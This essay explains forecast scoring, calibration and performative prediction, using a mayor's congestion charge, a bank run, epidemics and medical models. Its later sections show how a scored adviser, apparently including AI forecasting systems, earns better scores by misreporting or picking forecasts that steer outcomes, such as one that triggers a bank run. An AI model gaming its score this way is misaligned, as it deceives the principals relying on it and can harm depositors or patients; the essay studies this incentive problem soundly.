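# Why forecasts about a decision-maker's own choices resist scoring

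## How forecasts are scored and what the scoring assumes

Decision-makers often ask someone else what will happen. Here, the principal is the person or body that receives a forecast and makes the decision. The adviser is whoever supplies the forecast, such as an economist, a research institute, a betting market or an AI system. The usual reason to trust an adviser is a track record. To produce one, someone compares the adviser's earlier forecasts with what happened and calculates a score.

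Suppose a mayor wants to introduce a congestion charge and asks her adviser how likely it is to speed up traffic. She may learn little about the reliability of this forecast from the adviser's excellent record on several hundred questions about elections, commodity prices and the weather. The forecast can affect whether she introduces the charge and how councillors and drivers respond, whereas a forecast of rain does not affect the rain. If she drops the plan, nobody will find out what the charge would have done, so the forecast cannot be scored. Skill with elections and prices may also not carry over to an untried local policy.

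### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their ratings by "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

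Brier score = (p − y)²

An adviser who puts the chance of rain at 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The score is a loss, so lower is better. (Brier added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice the modern ones.)

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for very confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If it stays dry, raising the forecast of rain from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the Brier score only from 0.98 to just under 1, but increases the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. A forecast of exactly 1 would receive an infinite logarithmic score.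 *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. Developers also train large language models on the logarithmic score, which they call cross-entropy loss.

What the two scores share is properness. A scoring rule is proper if an adviser who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if only the true belief does so. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let the adviser believe that the event has probability q, and let p be the probability it states. It expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

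Expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the squared term contains p, and it falls to its minimum, zero, when p = q. An adviser who believes 0.7 and states 0.7 expects to lose 0.21. Stating 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.25, and stating 1 raises it to 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One is the plain gap between p and y, without the square. An adviser who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by stating 0.7 but only 0.30 by stating 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself", but under the unsquared gap, forecasting 1 for the likelier outcome and 0 for the other would minimize the forecaster's expected loss.

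### Error and unpredictability

The same algebra applies to someone evaluating the adviser's record, provided that q stands for the event's actual probability instead of the adviser's belief. The expected loss is then the sum of the error, (p − q)², which is the only part that measures the adviser, and the event's own unpredictability, q(1 − q). An adviser who knows and reports q exactly still loses an average of 0.25 on the toss of a fair coin and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance.

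Brier's own example illustrates the split. It rained on three of the ten occasions in his sample. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) on the modern scale, all of it from unpredictability that a constant forecast cannot reduce. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the squared difference between the forecast and the observed frequency, (0.2 − 0.3)². The forecasts in the sample scored 0.095 because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well.

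A raw score can therefore rank advisers the wrong way round. An adviser who says 0.15 about events with a 5% chance will average 0.0575, while one who correctly says 0.5 about events with an even chance will average a worse 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Weather forecasters often report a skill score instead, which is the share of a reference forecast's loss that the forecaster avoided. In Brier's sample, with the constant 0.3 as reference, this is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. Skill scores of this kind are generally not proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

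This problem affects current comparisons of humans and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and the latest models have answered entirely different questions, so the Institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. The Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes an earlier round in which the superforecasters led by 0.017 points. An adviser who always gave the true probabilities would score, on average, 0.023 points worse per question on events with a 13% chance than on events with a 10% chance, so a small misjudgement of difficulty could erase the whole lead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) calls the adjustment a serious attempt at a real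 problem but objects that the comparison remains partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the Institute itself lists the age of the human baseline among its caveats.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and one adviser gives it a probability of 0.001 while another gives it 0.15. The first adviser has the better expected Brier score, because the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance is 0.0024, compared with 0.01 for the second. The second has the better expected logarithmic score, with a penalty of 0.25 compared with 0.35, because the logarithmic rule heavily penalises the 0.001 forecast in the one case in twenty when the event occurs. A principal who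 worries mainly about rare disasters would have reason to look at the advisers' logarithmic scores.

### Calibration

Nobody observes q for a single event. A forecast of 80% may have been exactly right even if the event doesn't happen. Over many forecasts, though, a principal can check whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies. An adviser is calibrated if, for every probability it states, the events given that probability happen about that often. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen.

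Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 0.80 or higher, it rained about half the time. When they had put it below 0.20, it rained 7% of the time. Rain was more frequent when forecasts were higher, but the forecasters overstated its chance in the upper range, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

Calibration alone is a weak credential. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, an adviser who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists therefore divide the average score over a whole set of forecasts as follows:

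Average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the adviser's ability to tell cases apart. Uncertainty is the loss from giving the same calibrated forecast every time, and it depends on the questions, not the adviser. In Brier's ten forecasts, the uncertainty is 0.21 and the average loss is 0.095, so discrimination exceeded miscalibration by 0.115.

### What a track record takes for granted

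All of this assumes that q stays fixed whatever p the adviser chooses. The oldest statement of that assumption is in John McCarthy's 1956 paper on the value of information, which also gave the first clear definition of properness. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the paper's premise that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event". In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual subjective probabilities. The principal uses the forecast to choose an action, and the payoff depends on both the action and the weather. But the action does not change the weather, so acting on the forecast cannot make it more or less accurate.

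Later theorists mostly kept the premise, often without stating it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that earlier work on proper scoring rules assumes that predictions do not influence the events they concern. The algebra above depends on this assumption. If the forecast moves the event, q depends on p, so the adviser can influence the term q(1 − q), and the proof that honesty minimises expected loss fails.

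A track record also requires that someone observe the event, because (p − y)² cannot be computed without the outcome y. A question resolves when an observed outcome settles it. Questions that never resolve are left out of the average, however good or bad the adviser's forecasts on them were.

The remaining assumption is that the scored questions resemble those on which the principal will trust the adviser. This is the hardest assumption to test, because the principal usually consults an adviser on questions where no record exists yet. The recent success of AI forecasters has made it a practical concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports several AI systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence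 now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

These records are real, but they cover particular kinds of question. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from time series, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict, and the rest from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the complaint that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where an AI benefits from access to data rather than from judgement. The complaint applies less to the platform questions, which often concern novel, one-off events, and on which one AI system now also ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast. Even so, few principals can influence a share price or a conflict count, whereas a mayor can decide whether to adopt or drop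 her own congestion charge.

### Three forecasts around one decision

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, suggests that the main challenge may now be how to use accurate forecasts. This is partly because a decision-maker who asks "will it work?" could be asking for any of three forecasts, and each violates at least one assumption behind a track record.

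The mayor might ask the adviser about her own choice, such as whether the city will have a congestion charge by June. The question will have a clear answer, but she reads the forecast and can make it true or false as she likes. If the adviser says 0.9 and she goes ahead because she takes this as a sign that the council is behind her, the forecast has helped to bring about the event. This directly breaks the assumption that the forecast does not affect the event.

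She might instead ask for the overall chance that the average speed in the city centre will exceed 20 kilometres an hour next year. Suppose that the chance is 0.7 with the charge and 0.2 without it, and that she is 60% likely to introduce it. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. The adviser reports 0.50, which alarms the mayor, and her probability of introducing the charge rises to 90%. The overall chance is now 0.65, so the forecast became wrong when she read it. The same assumption fails here, though less visibly, because the forecast affects the outcome through her decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that responds to a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections by imposing measures that prevent them. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is called a fixed point, and there may not be one.

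She might instead ask what would follow each option. The adviser then gives a conditional forecast of 0.7 with the charge and 0.2 without. Neither number shifts when she reads the forecast, as long as it affects traffic only through her choice and nothing else drives both the choice and the traffic. Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasts of this form for that reason. The first condition fails if drivers change their routes because they have read the forecast. Even when both conditions hold, the assumption of observation fails, because if she introduces the charge, only the 0.7 forecast will ever resolve. Climate projections under several emissions scenarios have the same structure, since the world will follow at most one of them.

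Conditional questions, too, strain the assumption of resemblance. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes them from ordinary forecasting questions and from causal questions, which concern what a choice would bring about, not merely what tends to accompany it. It reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested, about a year earlier, whether AI systems' good results on ordinary questions carried over to conditional ones. The systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand them. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement but would not guess whether current systems are better or worse at such questions than an average intelligent person.

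## Forecasts that change what they predict

The mayor's adviser put the chance of faster traffic at 0.50, which alarmed her so much that the chance rose to 0.65. To see whether any other number would have stayed true once she had read it, let f(p) be the probability of the event after everyone concerned has reacted to a published forecast of p. An accurate forecast is then a fixed point, a value for which

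f(p) = p

Suppose the mayor grows keener on the charge the worse the traffic forecast looks. She is certain to introduce it if the forecast is 0.4 or lower, and above that she introduces it with probability 1.4 − p. The chance of faster traffic is still 0.7 with the charge and 0.2 without it, so for forecasts above 0.4

f(p) = 0.7 × (1.4 − p) + 0.2 × (p − 0.4) = 0.9 − 0.5p

A forecast of 0.50 produces a chance of 0.65, as before. But a forecast of 0.60 produces a chance of 0.60, because a mayor who reads it introduces the charge with probability 0.8. To arrive at 0.60, the adviser had to study traffic and also know how the mayor reacts to forecasts.

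### When an accurate forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic. Both used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

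Suppose an event either happens or does not, and let f(p) be its probability when the forecast is p. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, at least one forecast is accurate. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap f(p) − p is positive or zero at p = 0 and negative or zero at p = 1. The gap must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is an accurate forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to events with more than two outcomes.

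Simon was writing about elections, where some voters may join the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) and others may rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). In either case, at least one accurate forecast exists if the result shifts smoothly with the forecast. A smooth shift is plausible for a large electorate, because voters differ in what would sway them and few will switch at exactly the same forecast. It is much less plausible for a single decision-maker who acts as soon as a forecast crosses some threshold.

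The proof also doesn't show how to find the fixed point or whether there is only one. There is only one if the absolute value of f's slope stays below some constant smaller than 1, so that any change in the forecast produces a smaller change in what is being forecast. In the mayor's case the slope is never steeper than −0.5, so 0.60 is the only accurate forecast.

### A bank run and an epidemic

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

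f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper has three accurate forecasts. If it publishes a forecast between 0.1 and 0.6, a run is less likely than it said, and if it publishes one between 0.6 and 0.9, a run is more likely.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.476 | 0.250 |
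| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.718 | 0.203 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

If the newspaper prints 10%, most depositors stay calm and the bank probably survives. If it prints 90%, enough depositors withdraw their money that a run is likely. Both forecasts are accurate and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so neither accuracy nor the score gives the newspaper a reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

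In other cases no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues reduce the Covid-19 example to its simplest form. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 0.5, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always works, and without it infections always spread. Any forecast above 0.5 therefore leads to few infections, and any forecast of 0.5 or below leads to many. The function f is 1 up to the threshold and 0 beyond it, so f(p) never equals p. The least bad forecast is 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both score 1, the worst possible.

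An adviser may be unsure where the threshold lies. Oesterheld and colleagues let f stand for the adviser's beliefs, averaged over everything it does not know. If the adviser thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, f slopes down from 1 to 0 across that range and has a fixed point at 0.5. The adviser can then honestly forecast 0.5, but policymakers who know their own threshold will know that the forecast is wrong.

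Forecasters can avoid the problem by making conditional forecasts or by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 project that forecast so short a period ahead that new public health measures would hardly have had time to affect the numbers. Such forecasts are little use, however, to a government deciding whether to impose those measures.

### Telling people what they will choose

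The difficulty is sharpest when the event is the principal's own decision. Suppose the mayor asks her adviser whether she will introduce the charge, and is determined to prove it wrong by doing the opposite of whatever it calls more likely. Then f has the same shape as in the epidemic example, and the adviser cannot be right. If she treats the forecast as a recommendation and does whatever the adviser calls more likely, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both accurate, so the adviser can get a perfect score with either, even if it knows nothing about her or about traffic.

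A defiant mayor may be unpredictable even if the adviser keeps the forecast secret. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a chooser with the same facts, theories and computing power as the predictor can work out the prediction and then defy it. He concluded that human behaviour is in some cases essentially unpredictable.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument assumes both parties have time to finish their calculations. The predictor must work out what the chooser will do, which depends on the chooser's calculation, while the chooser must reproduce the predictor's. However long one party calculates, the other might need longer, so there may be no pair of time limits under which both finish. In 1968, Alvin Goldman accepted that announcing a prediction can falsify it, but pointed out that the announcement is one more cause the predictor can take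 into account. A predictor who does so may find a prediction that comes true even though the person has heard it. In the notation used here, such a prediction is a fixed point, and whether one exists depends on the person.

These replies preserve the idea that choices are predictable in principle, but they offer little help to an adviser, whose job is to tell the principal the forecast. A principal who wants to defy the forecast can then do so without calculating anything.

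People sometimes fulfil forecasts about themselves for fun. On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call with a list of words: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket had wagered about $84,000 on which words would come up. Armstrong told listeners that he had been tracking the market and wanted "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call" (Tangermann, *Coinbase CEO Pulls Up Predictions Market During Earnings Call*). Roberts (2025) found that some people in the industry worried about the ethics of the stunt, while others thought it was funny.

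The episode shows how little a score can mean on such a question. A trader who gave "staking" a 20% chance would have a Brier score of 0.64 on that word if it came up only in Armstrong's list. If Armstrong had left it off the list, the same forecast would have scored 0.04. The difference has nothing to do with how well the trader understood Coinbase. Armstrong also didn't need to react to any particular price, since the existence of the bets was enough to prompt him.

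Most people whose behaviour is forecast have much less control over the result than Armstrong did. In the preprint *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026), a company researcher, argues that anyone who claims that betting markets shape events must estimate how strongly the outcome responds to the price, which is the slope of f. Evidence that prices move is not enough. For example, Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to about 50% the next day, but Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused the panic among senior Democrats. Nechepurenko cites earlier work which found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated, and expects donors, officials and journalists to respond more than ordinary voters. So f may be nearly flat for a national election, but it is likely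 to be much steeper for a principal who commissioned the forecast in order to act on it.

### Retraining and performative prediction

Software developers face the same problem when people act on a model's output. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named it performative prediction. In one of their examples, a bank forecasts which borrowers will default and charges higher interest to those who look risky, which makes them more likely to default. Borrowers may also change their payment patterns to lower the risk the model predicts. Either way, the new data differ from the data the bank used to train the model.

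The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. In the simplest case, the model outputs a single probability and the developer trains it to minimise the Brier score. The forecast that minimises the score on last year's data is the frequency observed that year, so a model that forecast p last year will forecast f(p) this year. If many mayors reacted like the one above, successive forecasts would be 0.50, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.6125, converging on 0.60. Each round halves the error because the slope of f is −0.5.

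In the bank run, the result of repeated retraining depends on the starting forecast. A forecast of 0.50 leads to 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually 0.10, while a forecast of 0.65 climbs to 0.90. A forecast of 0.60 is accurate, but the slope there is about 1.2, so retraining magnifies even the smallest error and moves the forecast further from 0.60. In the epidemic, forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar condition for models with many parameters. Repeated retraining is sure to settle if the loss has enough curvature to single out one best model and the data respond smoothly and weakly enough to changes in the model.

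The model that emerges is performatively stable, which means that no other model would do better on the data that this model has produced. A performatively optimal model meets a different standard. It has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, if D(θ) is the distribution of data that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ, then

θ is stable if it minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ)) over all θ′

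θ is optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A developer can check stability by deploying one model and looking at the data that follow. Optimality is much harder to check, because it requires knowing how the world would have reacted to every other model.

In the bank-run example, all three accurate forecasts are stable, but none is optimal. Forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected Brier score. This forecast raises the probability of a run to 0.946, for an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.90. An adviser who wants a good score therefore has a motive to publish a forecast that is somewhat inaccurate and ruinous for the bank.

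### Accuracy by randomising

Until recently, guarantees that forecasts would settle down mostly required f to be smooth. Perdomo (the 2025 paper) drops this requirement and proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, in a particular sense of accurate. The forecaster chooses a list of tests. Each test is a function c that gives more or less weight to a case according to the forecast and the known facts about the case, x. The forecaster passes if, for every test on the list, the average weighted error is close to zero:

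|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε

With a single test that weights all cases equally, this requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome, the guarantee studied in 1954. Longer lists of tests can also require the averages to match among the young, the poor, or those who received a forecast near 0.8.

To meet the guarantee, the forecaster learns from repeated rounds of forecasts and outcomes. In one algorithm Perdomo describes, it looks for a number around which its past errors cancel out. If events were more common than forecast at every level, it forecasts 1, and if they were less common at every level, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it picks a level between those where it was too low and those where it was too high. After many rounds it stops learning and then picks one of its earlier forecasting rules at random for each new case. The error shrinks with the square root of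 the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts it to about a tenth.

In the epidemic example, the forecaster ends up switching at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, such as 0.501. Infections spread after the lower forecast and not after the higher one. They therefore spread half the time, and any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike will find hardly any fault. Scoring the two forecasts separately would show that 0.500 was always too low and 0.501 always too high.

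Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can be accurate in this sense and still predict outcomes poorly. Suppose that the probability of an event is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster who randomises between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test. The forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 0.5 on a fair coin toss and the worst that any fixed forecast could get in this setting. Always forecasting 0 would make the event's probability 0.01, and always forecasting 1 would make it 0.99, so either would have an expected score of 0.01. The calibrated forecaster does worse because these forecasts keep the probability near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

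The theorem therefore answers Morgenstern, but it is of little use to a decision-maker facing one large decision. Its guarantee applies to averages over many rounds in which people keep reacting the same way. A mayor decides on a congestion charge once, or perhaps a few times, and she may lose patience with an adviser who chooses forecasts partly at random.

### Medical models that harm patients

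Hospitals make the same kind of decision thousands of times and use models to guide them. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two cases. If a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return, and the forecast turns out wrong. If a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A simple count of hits and misses would score the second forecast above the first, even though the first helped the patient and the second may have caused a death.

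van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. In their main example, which is hypothetical but rests on realistic medical assumptions, a cancer centre wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and it reserves treatment for patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients whom it would have helped.

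An invented example shows what happens to the model's record. Half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived for six months, and the model learned these figures. The centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients with a forecast above 50%, so survival stays at 60% in the slow group but drops to 20% in the fast group.

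| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because using the model has widened the gap between the groups. The Brier score also improves, because death in the fast group has become more predictable. Anyone who judged the model by these two figures would call it a success, even though one in five patients with fast tumours now dies within six months for lack of treatment.

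A calibration check does reveal that something has changed, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. Useful and harmful models should therefore both lose their calibration at first. If the cancer centre responds by retraining, the model will predict 20%, the same patients will go without treatment, and the forecasts will be perfectly calibrated from then on. Retraining will have produced a performatively stable model and made the harm permanent.

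A model's discrimination, often measured by AUC, can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors use its forecasts to give an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack who previously received nothing, those people will have fewer heart attacks, and the model will separate them less well from people at low risk. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this fall would lose a useful tool. To interpret a change in AUC, an evaluator has to know whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted outcome is desirable.

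The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in how patients respond. They do not estimate how many real hospitals have such a model. They argue that the usual checks would not reveal one, because guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

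### Separating foresight from influence

A good score on a performative forecast shows that the forecast matched the outcome after people reacted to it. A skilled adviser whose forecasts barely affect the outcome can earn such a score, but so can an adviser who knows nothing and whose principal does whatever it predicts. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two. Perdomo notes that a forecaster who passes all the tests can appear to predict events very well without influencing them.

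Even when a forecast does not change the result, it may prevent the evidence that would have tested it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because they forecast that a patient will die, and the patient would have died even with treatment. The forecast was right and did not affect whether the patient survived, but the doctors cannot learn this from the death, which looks the same as one that treatment would have prevented.

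*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of them receives the treatment. Their survival may even get worse, which would seem to confirm the rule.

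Separating foresight from influence requires a comparison with cases in which nobody acted on the forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors, withholds it from others, and compares how their patients fare. Comparing the same hospital before and after it adopts the model is weaker, because other treatments and policies change in the meantime. The trial measures whether the forecasts help, which is usually what the principal wants to know. But it needs many similar decisions to randomise, which a hospital has and a mayor considering one congestion charge for one city does not.

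## How a scored adviser gains by steering the outcome

An adviser's expected Brier score is the squared error (p − q)² plus the event's unpredictability q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the event's probability. An adviser whose forecast influences the event can improve its score by lowering either term. A forecast that moves q closer to 0 or 1 lowers the second term, and this reduction may be larger than any increase in squared error.

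### A misreport that pays

Suppose the mayor's congestion charge needs the city council's approval, and the council would approve it with probability 0.6 if nobody published a forecast. Some councillors like to vote with the winning side, so a published forecast of p changes the probability to

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p

The only accurate forecast is 60%, but it does not get the best score.

| Forecast | Resulting chance | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
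|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

Putting f(p) into the formula for the expected loss and collecting terms gives

Expected loss = 0.232 + 0.2(p − 0.8)²

The adviser therefore scores best by forecasting 80%, which raises the chance of approval to 68% and still overstates it by 12 percentage points. An adviser who claims to be certain of approval scores no worse than one who tells the truth.

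Slight misreports carry an especially small penalty. If the adviser forecasts 61% instead of 60%, the chance of approval rises to 60.4%. The forecast is then off by 0.6 points, which adds 0.00004 to the expected loss, but the vote is also slightly more predictable, which subtracts 0.0008. For small misreports, the penalty grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain grows in proportion to it.

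The logarithmic score has the same defect. Under that rule, the adviser's best forecast is about 73%, which makes approval about 65% likely. When people react against a forecast, the adviser shifts it in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the mayor grew keener on the charge as the traffic forecast worsened, and the only accurate forecast of faster traffic was 60%. Her adviser would get the best expected Brier score by forecasting 57.5%, because the slightly lower forecast raises the chance of faster traffic to about 61%.

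### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast between 0 and 1, people could react in a way that makes that forecast the only accurate one and yet gives another forecast a better expected score. The proof starts with an audience so suggestible that every forecast is accurate. Some forecasts still score better than others, because a strictly proper rule gives an honest adviser a better expected score on some probabilities than on others. The proof then makes the audience slightly less suggestible, so that the event's probability moves almost all the way to the forecast. If the change is small enough, the ranking of the scores stays the same. For example, suppose that 50% is the only accurate forecast, and that any other forecast pulls the probability nine-tenths of the way from 50% towards itself. Forecasting 100%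 makes the event 95% likely and has an expected Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the accurate forecast (lower is better).

One might hope that such reactions are rare. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, calculus shows that if the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The left side is the adviser's error. The right side is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50% or a small change in it would have no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the reaction is smooth and comes at random from a broad enough family, the chance that an accurate forecast between 0 and 1 also gets the best score is zero. This does not mean that the error must be large.

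The equation also implies that the error cannot exceed the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%, and so cannot exceed half that slope. In the council example the limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is exactly the adviser's error. For any smooth scoring rule and any number of outcomes, the bound depends on how steep the expected score of an honest forecast is and how sharply it curves. A principal who is confident that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by no more than a tenth of a point can therefore expect a score-seeking adviser to be off by at most 5 points. Stronger influence leads to less accurate forecasts. If the slope in the council example were 0.5 instead of 0.4, with 60% still the accurate forecast, the adviser would do best by forecasting 100%, which would make approval 80% likely.

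To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes, 948 of which finished running. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, which is the distance that results from overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The strength of the influence predicted the error only loosely, with a correlation of 0.31, and the position of the accurate forecast had a larger but less reliable effect. The simulations show that errors of this size are easy to produce, but not how often they occur, because the reactions were random matrices rather than measurements of how people respond.

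### Choosing among accurate forecasts

An adviser can steer the outcome without misreporting when more than one forecast is accurate. In the bank-run example, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same Brier score, and both have a logarithmic score of 0.33.

The tie arises only because 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%. If the calmer forecast had been 15%, its expected score would have been 0.128, and the adviser would have done better with the 90% forecast, which causes a run. The newspaper could break the tie in the bank's favour by adding a penalty of 0.1 to the score whenever a run happens. The rule would still be proper for an adviser who cannot affect the bank, since the penalty does not depend on the forecast. An adviser who can affect the bank would have an expected score of 0.10 with the 10% forecast and 0.18 with the 90% forecast. But the newspaper would then be rewarding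 an outcome as well as accuracy, and would have to decide how much each outcome is worth.

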